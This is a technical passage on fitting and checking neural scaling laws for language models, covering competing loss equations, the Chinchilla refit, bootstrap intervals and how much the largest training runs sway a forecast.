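Kaplan and colleagues used pure power laws. In their fits, loss falls as C^(−0.050) with compute C when it is allocated efficiently, as N^(−0.076) with model size N when data is plentiful, and as D^(−0.095) with dataset size D when the model is large. Under the compute law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the total loss by 11%, without limit. They saw no flattening at the upper end of their range, but noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero.

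Their compute exponent is close to the 0.044 in the example, where the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.178. A very small exponent can therefore result from fitting an equation without a floor. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) found the same pattern in real language models, where the exponents for loss against training data were small without a floor and close to one third with one.

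Kaplan and colleagues also combined model size and data in one equation, which later researchers extended. The table lists the main alternatives. In it, x is any single measure of scale, such as compute, and the other letters are fitted coefficients.

| Equation | Formula for the loss | Coefficients | Loss at unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | aC^(−b) | 2 | Zero |
| Power law with a floor | E + HC^(−γ) | 3 | E |
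| Kaplan's joint equation | [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β | 4 | Zero |
| Standard equation | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 | E |
| Kaplan's equation with a floor | E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β | 5 | E |
| Coupled equation | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ | 6 | E |
| Broken power law, one break | E + bx^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) | 6 | E |
| Farseer | exp(a₁N^p + b₁) + exp(a₂N^q + b₂) × D^(−exp(a₃N^r + b₃)) | 9 | Close to zero in the published fit |

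### Letting model size and data interact

In the standard equation, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Kaplan's joint equation does not have this property, because it adds the two penalties before raising the sum to a power. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) added a floor to Kaplan's equation to get one that could be converted from one training dataset to another. In their experiments, the reducible losses of matching models trained on two datasets were related by a power law. Applying that power law to Kaplan's equation with a floor gives another equation of the same form, whereas the standard equation changes form. They used 88 models for each of six datasets and extrapolated to 20 times the largest fitted compute, but did not settle which equation is correct.

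The coupled equation includes all these cases. With κ = 1 it is the standard equation, with β = 1 it is Kaplan's with a floor, and setting E to zero as well gives Kaplan's original. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) lists four papers from 2025 and 2026 that use it, including Videau and colleagues' *Skaling*. When κ is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. The extra exponent does not change the best split of a compute budget, because raising the sum of the penalties to a power leaves its minimum at the same split. Along the best split, the loss is still a power law in compute plus a floor, but the exponent is multiplied by κ. The coupled and standard equations therefore differ mainly for runs with unusually many or few tokens per parameter, which is where Videau and colleagues found the standard equation's largest errors.

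Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed the Farseer equation in *Predictable Scale*. They trained models of 21 sizes, from 201 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on amounts of data (D) spaced a factor of √2 apart. For each size, they subtracted the loss at one amount of data from the loss at the next, which cancels every part of the loss that depends on model size alone. The differences followed a power law in D whose coefficient and exponent varied with model size (N). They then fitted smooth functions of N to the coefficients, the exponents and the remaining loss.

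In the published fit, the data exponent is about 0.42 at 201 million parameters and 0.21 at 6.4 billion. The coefficient on the data term also changes with model size, so going from 100 to 200 billion tokens still lowers the larger model's loss more, by about 0.013 bits per character compared with 0.006 for the smaller model.

Farseer has no separate floor. Its model-size term, exp(−0.021N^0.169 − 0.091), is about 0.35 bits per character at 6.4 billion parameters, 0.20 at 100 billion and 0.10 at a trillion, and continues toward zero. Farseer could therefore under-predict loss very far from the data, for the same reason as a pure power law.

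### Breaks in the curve

All the equations so far assume one smooth trend. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) allows the slope to change at certain scales, called breaks. In the one-break version in the table, reducible loss falls with exponent c₀ well below scale d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. The coefficient f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds three coefficients. With no breaks, the equation is an ordinary power law with a floor.

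This flexibility is most useful for benchmark scores, which can stay flat and then improve suddenly. On 20 language tasks, mostly benchmarks and translation, the broken power law extrapolated best in 75% of cases. Five of the tasks measured language-model loss, and it extrapolated best on three of them, by small margins. Its errors were 0.04 to 0.10%, compared with 0.03 to 0.17% for a power law with a floor and 0.6 to 1.7% for one without.

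The equation also cannot forecast a break beyond the data. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the slope changed at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. If all of a developer's runs lie before a break, their forecast past the break will be wrong even though the fit is good, whichever equation they use.

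### Comparing equations by extrapolation

Until 2022, researchers generally reported the coefficients that best fitted their runs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argued for choosing equations and coefficients by how well they predict larger runs instead. In their main example, the error rate of an image classifier, power laws with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 all matched the curve up to 500 million training examples. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples.

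They applied the same test to the loss of five language models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, fitting each equation to the first half of the range of training data and predicting the second half. Typical errors were 1.5 to 2.3% without a floor and 0.06 to 0.19% with one, a reduction of 9 to 25 times. This is strong evidence for including a floor, because the difference was clear even when extrapolating to only twice as much data.

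Li, Zheng and colleagues similarly compared Farseer with the standard equation by fitting both to their grid of small runs and predicting the loss of six runs that were not in the grid. These included a run with a 25.1-billion-parameter model, runs on more data, and runs with combinations of N and D between the grid points. The average error was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the standard equation. On the 25.1-billion-parameter model, Farseer's error was 0.47%.

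Adding larger models to the fit reduced Farseer's error on the 25.1-billion-parameter model, but the standard equation's error stayed high. An error that persists as more runs are added to the fit usually means that the equation has the wrong shape. On the fitted runs, the standard equation predicted too low a loss for small amounts of training data and too high a loss for large amounts.

However, the test covers only a short extrapolation. The 25.1-billion-parameter model is about four times the size of the largest fitted model, although the paper describes the gap as more than an order of magnitude. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) calculated that the large runs held back from the Farseer fit used only 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of the fitted runs. The results therefore favour Farseer for short extrapolations over a wide range of N and D, but they don't show whether its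 missing floor causes errors at 100 or 1,000 times the compute.

### Where the standard equation breaks down

Bryant and Liu point out three situations that the standard equation cannot describe.

The equation overestimates the loss after very little training. Its predicted loss grows without limit as N or D approaches zero, but a real model that has learned nothing can do no worse, on average, than guessing uniformly, which gives a loss of 10.4 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000. With Besiroglu's coefficients, the data penalty alone is 13.3 nats after a million tokens.

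**Overfitting.** A model that is too large for its data can memorize the training examples and do worse on new ones, but the equation predicts that a larger model is always better for a fixed amount of data. When Bryant and Liu trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from 60,000 images, those with about 250,000 parameters did best.

**Repeated data.** One pass over 100 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion process the same number of tokens, but the second gives the model much less to learn from. The standard equation uses one quantity, D, for both the tokens processed and the distinct tokens available.

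Their replacement separates these two quantities. T is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, D is the number of distinct tokens, and L₀ is the loss from guessing uniformly:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^p/D^q

The first two terms of h correspond to the penalties in the standard equation, and the third represents overfitting. Dividing by 1 + h keeps the loss below L₀. The equation reduces to the standard one when h is small, the data is fresh, and overfitting is negligible.

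For a typical large run on fresh data, the ceiling has little direct effect on the predicted loss. With a floor of 1.82 nats and a ceiling of 10.4, it lowers the prediction by only about 0.003 nats for a Chinchilla-sized run, compared with about 0.4 for a run with a loss of 3.5 nats. The ceiling can therefore affect the forecast for a large run mainly through the smallest runs in the fit, which may pull the other coefficients away from their best values. Repeated data is a more serious problem for developers running short of text, because the standard equation will under-predict their loss if they count each repeat as new data.

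### What extra coefficients buy and cost

Bryant and Liu compared the equations on five published sets of language-model runs, holding out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute. The table gives the typical percentage error on those runs.

| Runs | Number of runs | Standard | Broken, two breaks | Farseer | Bryant and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's | 245 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
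| Mostly repeated data | 232 | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Up to 640 tokens per parameter | 35 | 3.7% | 12.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Porian's, with Kaplan's settings | 238 | 9.8% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Farseer's | 400 | 2.2% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The broken power law does badly because it describes the whole table with one measure of scale, however many breaks it has. Farseer clearly beats the standard equation on its own 400 runs and on Hoffmann's 245, but its nine coefficients bring no improvement with only 35 runs. When Bryant and Liu refitted both equations to random resamples of those 35 runs, the error ranged from 1.3 to 6.0% for the standard equation and from 1.4 to 11.4% for Farseer. No equation did well on the runs with Kaplan's settings, so a more flexible equation does not make up for poor tuning.

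Bryant and Liu's own equation has eight fitted coefficients and the lowest error in every row. On Hoffmann's runs, the improvement seems to come from a more flexible data term rather than from accounting for overfitting. Those runs made a single pass over the data, and the overfitting term fitted to them barely depends on model size and acts as a second power law in D.

That flexibility makes the floor much harder to estimate. Bryant and Liu's fit to Hoffmann's runs puts it at 1.46 nats, with a 95% range of 0.42 to 1.88. Besiroglu and colleagues' five-coefficient fit, which left out five outliers, gave the floor a standard error of only 0.03. For Porian's runs, Bryant and Liu's best estimate is zero, with a range up to 2.17. An equation can predict runs just beyond those in the table very well and still leave the floor almost unknown.

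Extra coefficients can also have strange effects at extreme scales. In Bryant and Liu's fit to the Farseer runs, p (0.195) is larger than q (0.164), so the overfitting term grows when N and D grow in proportion, and the predicted loss eventually starts to rise. Nothing in the data supports this rise, which would occur only far beyond any feasible run.

Complex equations are also harder to fit. Li, Zheng and colleagues fitted Farseer by ordinary regression from more than 30,000 starting points, and the errors were still about ten times those of their step-by-step method. That method needs runs with several amounts of data at every model size, which a small set of experiments rarely includes. Mlodozeniec and Frei show that even for the standard equation, different values of its five coefficients can fit almost equally well but predict different losses at larger scales.

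The floor is worth including even when there are few runs. If a developer had only the first, middle and last of the five runs in the worked example, an error of 0.003 nats in the last loss would move the fitted floor by 0.08 nats and the forecast at 1,000 times the compute by 0.04 nats. Leaving out the floor causes a forecast error of 0.27 nats.

The choice of equation depends on the runs available. If they all have about the same number of tokens per parameter as the target, a power law in compute with a floor is enough. If the number of parameters and the number of tokens vary separately over a few dozen runs, the standard equation is a reasonable default, and the coupled equation is worth trying if its residuals change sign between low and high ratios of tokens to parameters. Farseer needs a grid of hundreds of runs. If data is repeated, the equation should count distinct tokens separately.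 When two equations predict held-out runs about equally well, the gap between their forecasts for the target is a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

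## Fitting the coefficients and checking the result

Once the runs and the equation are chosen, a program searches for the coefficients that best fit the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known scaling law with coefficients from a search that stopped too soon. The mistake is barely noticeable on small training runs, but it lowers the forecast for a model of Chinchilla's size by 0.05 nats, equivalent to a tenfold difference in compute.

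### The usual procedure

Most researchers fit the standard equation the way Hoffmann and colleagues did:

1. Take the natural logarithm of every measured loss. A gap of 0.01 between two log losses is then a gap of about 1%, whether the loss is 2 nats or 4.
2. Search for ln E, ln A and ln B instead of E, A and B. This keeps all three positive and brings them to similar sizes.
3. For each run, calculate the residual z, which is the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the measured loss.
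4. Convert each residual to a Huber loss, which is z²/2 if |z| is at most δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if it is larger. The usual threshold δ is 0.001.
5. Add up the Huber losses of all the runs. This sum is the objective, the number to minimise.
6. From a guessed set of coefficients, run L-BFGS, an algorithm that moves downhill in steps using the slope of the objective and an estimate of its curvature. It stops when further steps bring almost no improvement.
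7. Repeat from a grid of other guesses and keep the coefficients with the lowest objective.

The original grid has five values each for α, β and ln E, and six each for ln A and ln B, which makes 4,500 starting points.

The Huber loss is a penalty on the curve's errors, separate from a model's loss on text, and it limits the influence of runs far from the curve. A run that misses the curve by 5% counts 11 times as much as one that misses by 0.5%, compared with 100 times as much under squared errors. The usual threshold is 0.1%, and most runs miss by more than that, so the objective is close to a sum of absolute errors. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a larger threshold made the curve follow the low-compute runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs badly.

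The fit needs many starting points because the objective can have several local minima, and L-BFGS finds only one near its start. Li and colleagues tried different starting points on three sets of runs. On one set, most choices gave very similar laws. On their own runs, starting from every point in the grid gave a law quite different from the one they got by starting from only the best grid point.

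### Parabolas at fixed compute

Another common method avoids the search over five coefficients. The developer picks several compute budgets and trains models of different sizes at each one. For each budget, the developer fits a parabola to the losses as a function of the logarithm of model size and takes its lowest point as the best size. The developer then fits a power law relating the best size to the compute budget, C. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and found that the best size grows as C^0.49. To forecast loss as well, the developer must also fit a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each budget.

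Meta, DeepSeek and many others have used parabolas, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method is biased even when the losses contain no noise. If α and β differ, one side of the loss curve is steeper than the other, and the parabola's lowest point misses the true one. With Hoffmann's exponents, the forecast of the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOPs was 0.3% too low when the model sizes ran from half to twice the optimum, and 5.1% too low when they ran from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. With one exponent three times the other, these errors were 1.7% and 23%.

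This shift is the same at every budget, so the exponent for the best size is still right. But if the range of sizes drifts away from the optimum as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too. This easily happens because the developer has to guess the optimum beforehand.

Czech and colleagues also recovered the fixed-compute runs for Meta's Llama 3 from a published figure. Fitting parabolas to these runs reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for the number of tokens, but gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the standard equation did. They estimate that using the higher count would waste 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or $1.4 million. After they removed off-centre runs and compute budgets whose loss curves had no clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed.

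This bias hardly matters for a loss forecast, because under Besiroglu's equation a 6.5% difference in compute at that scale changes the loss by only about 0.001 nats. Noise is the larger drawback, since even in simulations where the parabolas had no bias, the variance of the estimated exponent was about eight times that of a direct fit.

### Flat directions and the choice of objective

The direct fit is harder to compute because the objective is far steeper in some directions than in others. In one simulated example, Czech and colleagues found that its curvature was 350 billion times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The steep directions mostly changed the exponents α and β, while the flat ones changed A and B. An optimiser can therefore fit the exponents quickly, then stop before A and B reach their best values because further steps improve the objective very little.

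Czech and colleagues avoid this with variable projection. Once the exponents α and β are fixed, the predicted loss is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values exactly. The program only has to search over α and β, which reduces the ratio of curvatures in the same example to about 11.

One comparison of the methods used simulated runs with noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats, which is more than in most real experiments. The largest error in the exponent for the best model size was 716% with parabolas, 296% with a direct fit from one random start, 44% with logged coefficients and a grid of starts, and 34% with variable projection. Logging the coefficients and using a grid of starts therefore removes most of the risk of a large error.

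Variable projection needs squared errors, so it cannot minimise the usual Huber loss on log losses. This restriction matters because the objective affects the forecast. When Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs both ways, squared errors gave a floor of 1.905 nats and a data exponent of 0.459, while a Huber loss gave 1.827 and 0.408. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the first fit predicts a loss of 2.02 nats and the second 1.98. Mlodozeniec and Frei report informally that fitting errors in log loss extrapolates better than fitting errors in raw loss. A developer can fit with both objectives and see how far the forecasts differ.

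### The Epoch AI replication

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish a table of their runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, read 245 of them from a figure. The file stored the figure as drawing instructions rather than pixels, so they could recover the exact position of each dot, which gave the model size and compute. The dot's colour gave the loss to within about 0.01 nats.

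The recovered model sizes are less certain because the size axis had no tick marks, but errors in them probably matter little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found three possible readings of the model sizes in the original paper, with differences of up to 15.2%. Switching between them made no meaningful difference to the estimated law or the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

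Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs with unusually high losses, up to 70% above those of other models with similar compute. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4. They then repeated the original procedure on the other 240 runs and got different coefficients. The original paper's source file contained more precise values than the printed text, so there are three sets of coefficients to compare.

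| Coefficient | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Two faults explain the differences.

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data penalty at 100 billion tokens by 13%, or 0.04 nats. The effect is this large because the equation raises the number of tokens to the power β, so the rounding multiplies the penalty by (10¹¹)^0.0049, which is 1.13.

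Hoffmann and colleagues' optimiser stopped too early because they averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't move the minimum of the objective, but it divides every improvement by the number of runs. Suppose an optimiser stops when a step improves the objective by less than 10⁻⁷. With 400 runs, a step that lowers the sum by 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the average by only 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the search would continue with the sum but stop with the average. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, confirmed that averaging had caused the early stop.

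Rounding accounts for 87% of the gap in fit between the printed coefficients and the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues measured fit by log-likelihood, which is higher when the measured losses are more probable under the equation. It was 562 for the printed coefficients, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. The difference between the unrounded coefficients and the refit is still far too large to be chance.

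According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 coefficients also imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods in the 2022 paper. The exact ratio depends on the compute budget. At Chinchilla's budget, it is 59 under the unrounded 2022 coefficients, 93 under the printed ones and 18 under the refit. According to the refitted equation, a model trained with 59 tokens per parameter would have a loss only 0.003 nats above the lowest achievable with the same compute.

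Besiroglu and colleagues found that including the five dropped runs left their main conclusions unchanged, with a best ratio of about 26 tokens per parameter. However, it raised the fitted floor from 1.82 to 1.89 and β from 0.366 to 0.452, which raises the forecast for a model of Chinchilla's size from 1.97 to about 2.01 nats. The Huber loss reduced the influence of the five runs but did not remove it.

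### How the faults change a forecast

The table below compares the three sets of coefficients. The first two rows are within the range of the original experiments, and the third has Chinchilla's dimensions.

| Parameters | Tokens | 2024 refit | 2022, unrounded | Refit minus unrounded | 2022, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.531 | Under 0.001 in size | 2.580 |
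| 5 billion | 100 billion | 2.219 | 2.204 | 0.015 | 2.236 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 | 0.053 | 1.937 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 1.795 | 0.083 | 1.801 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 | 0.124 | 1.690 |

For the billion-parameter model, the refit and the unrounded 2022 equation predict almost the same loss, because the 2022 equation's floor is 0.124 nats lower but its data penalty is 0.122 nats higher. As the number of tokens grows, both data penalties shrink toward zero, while the difference between the floors stays the same. The gap between the two predicted losses therefore approaches 0.124 nats.

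At Chinchilla's size, the gap of 0.053 nats corresponds to about a tenfold difference in compute under the refitted equation. For the trillion-parameter model, the unrounded 2022 forecast of 1.795 nats is below the lowest loss the refitted equation allows, so no amount of compute would reach it if the refit is right. The refit has better support because it matches the same runs more closely and agrees with the other methods on model size, but its forecasts for these large models are still extrapolations.

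Rounding has the opposite pattern. It raises the predicted loss of the billion-parameter model by 0.05 nats, which is easy to see in the fit, but changes the forecast for the trillion-parameter model by less than 0.01. At Chinchilla's size, the printed coefficients happen to give a forecast closer to the refit's than the unrounded ones do, because rounding raised the forecast and early stopping lowered it.

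### The bootstrap and the interval that was too narrow

A bootstrap estimates how much a fitted coefficient would vary if the researchers had used a different set of training runs. The program draws runs at random from the original table, for example 240 draws from a table of 240, putting each run back before the next draw. Some runs appear several times, and on average about 37% do not appear. The program fits the equation to this resample, records the coefficients and repeats, usually hundreds or thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 80% of a coefficient's recorded values is its 80% interval.

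From 4,000 resamples, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that β/(α + β), the exponent that sets how the best model size grows with compute, is 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. This gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Hoffmann and colleagues had published an interval from 0.454 to 0.455, about 50 times narrower. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval this narrow would have required about 2,500 times as many runs as Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, or about 600,000. The original study had between 400 and 500.

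Early stopping caused this problem too. In each refit, the optimiser stopped soon after it started, so the coefficients stayed close to their starting values whichever runs were in the resample, and the recorded values were nearly identical. The published interval does not contain 0.4565, the exponent implied by the unrounded coefficients.

Hoffmann and colleagues also used an unusual form of the bootstrap, with 100 samples that each contained 80% of the runs. If they sampled without replacement, any two samples would share most of their runs, and the interval would be about half as wide as a standard one. That would still leave a factor of about 25 in the interval's width unexplained.

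Sun and Xiao, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), checked the correction using another figure from the same paper. Their program recovered 115 of the fixed-compute runs. The height of each dot in this figure gives the loss, so they did not have to read it from a colour. They estimated an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. These runs come from the same experiments as Epoch AI's, so the result is not independent evidence about scaling, but it makes it very unlikely that errors in reading the first figure caused the wide interval.

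Sun and Xiao could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every refit from the coefficients already fitted to the full data. This shortcut should be a problem mainly when the optimiser also stops before reaching the minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap too, but their optimiser came very close to the minimum, and their interval was wide.

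### Checking a published fit

More than half of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed give little or no information about how their equations were fitted. A reader who has the coefficients and a table of runs can still check the result.

1. Recalculate some published numbers from the coefficients. If the exponents have only two decimals, rounding can change the data penalty at a trillion tokens by up to 15%. With four decimals, the change is at most 0.14%. Look for unrounded values in the authors' code or source files. Take all five coefficients from the same fit, because an error in B is partly offset by the matching error in β.

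2. Plot the residuals against model size, number of tokens, compute and tokens per parameter. They should be scattered around zero with no trend. With the printed 2022 coefficients, they were visibly off-centre. With the unrounded ones, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the plot looked almost as good as their own, so a clean plot does not rule out early stopping.

3. Run the fit again with the Huber losses added up, a stricter stopping rule and many starting points. If the objective falls noticeably, the published search had not finished. Starting only from the published coefficients is not enough. When Li and colleagues did this with the recovered Chinchilla runs, they got nearly the same law back, although the full grid found a better fit. The original fault is also easy to repeat. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber losses and used a standard program's default settings, and on four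 published sets of runs the objective ended 2 to 180% above its minimum. Averaging may be part of the reason.

4. Compare the result with a different method. The 2022 paper already contained a warning: for a model with 67 billion parameters, parabolas gave a best training length of 1.7 trillion tokens and the direct fit gave 4.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curve in the trend and to the Huber loss giving less weight to small runs. This was a reasonable explanation, but most of the disagreement disappeared once the optimiser ran to the end. When two methods disagree this much, look for a mistake in the fit before looking for a cause in the data.

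5. Repeat the bootstrap, starting each refit from several points away from the published coefficients. If the new interval is many times wider than the published one, or the published interval leaves out its own best estimate, the original refits probably stopped early.

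## Finding out how much the largest runs decide

A developer can choose a sound equation, fit it correctly and still get a forecast that depends mainly on one run. Suppose there are four runs, each with four times the compute of the one before, and the target has 256 times the compute of the largest. If the developer already knows the loss floor E, a 1% error in the largest run's reducible loss moves the forecast by 1.9%. If the developer has to estimate E from the same four runs, the same error moves the forecast about six times as much.

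### Leverage in a straight-line fit

With a known floor and a good split of compute in every run, reducible loss is a power law in compute, which is a straight line in logarithms. Suppose there are K runs. Let u_j be the natural log of run j's compute and y_j the natural log of its reducible loss, L_j − E. Least squares gives the line a slope of

b = Σ (u_j − ū) y_j / S_uu

Here ū is the average of the u_j, and S_uu = Σ (u_j − ū)² measures how widely the runs are spread. The line passes through the average point (ū, ȳ), so its prediction at the target's log compute, u*, is ȳ + b(u* − ū). Substituting for b and collecting the terms in each y_j gives

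ŷ(u*) = Σ h_j y_j, with h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S_uu

The log forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the measured log losses, and the weight h_j is the leverage of run j. An error of ε in y_j moves the log forecast by h_j × ε, as Lourie and colleagues note in their analysis of how errors in small runs spread to a forecast.

For four evenly spaced runs, the size of the spacing cancels, so the runs can be numbered 1 to 4. Then ū = 2.5 and S_uu = 5, and a target four steps beyond the largest run is at 8. The largest run's leverage is 1/4 + (8 − 2.5)(4 − 2.5)/5 = 1.9. If each step doubles both the parameters and the tokens, compute grows by a factor of 4 per step and 256 over four steps. Marin's advance forecast for its largest Delphi run covered a similar distance.

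| Run | One step beyond (4 times the compute) | Three steps (64 times) | Four steps (256 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 (largest) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Typical forecast error if each run has an independent 1% error | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% |

The smallest run has a negative weight because raising its loss makes the line steeper, which lowers the forecast. At four steps, the largest run contributes 57% of the forecast's variance, the smallest 31%, and the two middle runs together 12%.

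The weights always add up to 1, so if poor tuning raises every run's reducible loss by 1%, the forecast also rises by 1%. Uneven tuning is much worse. If the largest run's reducible loss is 1% too high and the smallest run's is 1% too low, the four-step forecast is 3.3% too high.

### When the floor has to be fitted too

In practice, nobody knows the floor. To see what difference this makes, we can start with four runs of 10¹⁹, 4 × 10¹⁹, 1.6 × 10²⁰ and 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients give losses of 2.927, 2.684, 2.494 and 2.346 nats for these runs. We then raise only the last loss by 0.005 nats, about 0.2%, and forecast the loss of a run of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

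| Fit | Exponent | Floor | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact losses | 0.178 | 1.817 | 2.014 |
| Largest run 0.005 too high, floor known | 0.176 | 1.817 | 2.017 |
| Largest run 0.005 too high, floor fitted | 0.189 | 1.867 | 2.036 |

The forecast rises by less than 0.004 nats when the floor is known, but when the floor is fitted it rises by 0.023 nats, equivalent to a factor of 1.8 in compute. The fitted floor moves by 0.05 nats, ten times the original error.

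The floor is so sensitive because the only evidence for it is how quickly the improvements shrink. From one run to the next, the exact losses fall by 0.243, 0.190 and 0.148 nats, and each drop is 78% of the previous one. The small error reduces the last drop to 0.143, which is 75% of the one before. The curve then seems to level off sooner, so the fitted floor is higher.

A fit estimates the floor more accurately when the runs' losses are closer to it, partly because many errors shrink along with the reducible loss. In the example, 1% of the largest run's reducible loss is 0.0053 nats, and an error of that size moves the estimated floor by about 0.05 nats. If all four runs had 256 times as much compute, a 1% error would be 0.002 nats and would move the estimate by about 0.02 nats.

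The fitted floor can affect which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared applying normalization, an operation that keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale, before each block of the network (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). They used models of 4 and 34 million parameters for the fits and models of 134 million to check them. Pre-norm did better at every size tested. When each design had its own fitted floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at larger scales, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead. The apparent reversal came from the floors, which the small runs could not determine, so it is poor evidence for post-norm.

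### Refitting without the largest runs

A developer can test how much the largest runs affect the forecast by fitting the curve to all the runs, then without the largest, then without the two largest. The developer records the exponent, the floor and the forecast each time. At least four runs should remain in the last fit, because a power law with a floor can pass exactly through three.

In a straight-line fit, adding a run changes the log forecast by the run's leverage times the gap between its measured log loss and the log loss predicted from the other runs. If the largest of the four runs has a loss 0.5% above the prediction from the other three, including it raises the four-step forecast by 0.95%.

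Two common faults produce different patterns. The table below adds two larger runs to the earlier example, making six runs from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs, and gives forecasts for a run with 256 times the compute of the largest. The correct loss for that run is 1.937 nats. The middle columns show a power law with a floor, fitted after poor tuning has raised the largest run's loss by 0.01 nats. The last two columns show a power law without a floor, fitted to exact losses.

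| Runs fitted | Exponent and floor, one badly tuned run | Forecast | Exponent, no floor in the equation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.187, 1.853 | 1.957 | 0.045 | 1.637 |
| Without the largest | 0.178, 1.817 | 1.937 | 0.049 | 1.570 |
| Without the two largest | 0.178, 1.817 | 1.937 | 0.053 | 1.498 |

If one run is bad, the results jump when the developer removes it and then stay the same as the developer removes more runs, whereas a wrong equation makes them keep drifting in one direction. Here each larger run raises the forecast, which suggests that the forecast from all six is still too low. Real runs are noisier, so the patterns will be less clear. A jump also doesn't prove that the largest run is bad, because it may be the only run large enough to show a real change in the trend.

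*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about the Delphi models, lets readers try this test on real runs. It covers midtraining, a further stage of training on a chosen mixture of data, and measures loss on mathematical text. For each mixture and learning rate, the page fits a power law with a floor to models whose original training used 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. It holds out the models at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs, about 3 and 33 times the largest compute used in the fit.

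A slider lowers the upper compute limit of the fit. Setting it to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs removes the largest fitted model, which should worsen predictions for the held-out models, according to the page's instructions. Lowering the limit further makes the fit collapse. Leverage explains why losing one model matters so much. If a series like this had five evenly spaced sizes and a known floor, removing the largest would raise the fourth run's leverage on the forecast at 10²² FLOPs from 0.7 to 1.9. The forecast error caused by independent errors in the runs would then be about 50% larger.

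Refitting can miss a fault that grows smoothly with scale. *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)*, a companion page, shows one such fault in the same models. Some documents in the mathematics test set had near-duplicates in the training data. At large compute, the fitted curve bends down more steeply on the original test set than on versions with those documents removed. This is apparently because larger models memorize more. Contamination therefore lowers the loss most in the largest runs, which have the highest leverage on the fit, and makes the forecast too low for new text.

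### How many runs to train at each size

Leverage also suggests how to divide a fixed budget. Lourie and colleagues consider a developer who tries M_j random combinations of hyperparameters at each size j and keeps the best loss. They want the split that makes the forecast error as small as possible, under four assumptions:

- The expected gap between the best loss found and the true optimum is A_j × M_j^(−2/g_j), where g_j is the effective number of hyperparameters and A_j sets the size of the gap.
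- The total cost is the sum of M_j × c_j, where c_j is the cost of one run. They take c_j to be proportional to the number of parameters, but the algebra works for any known costs.
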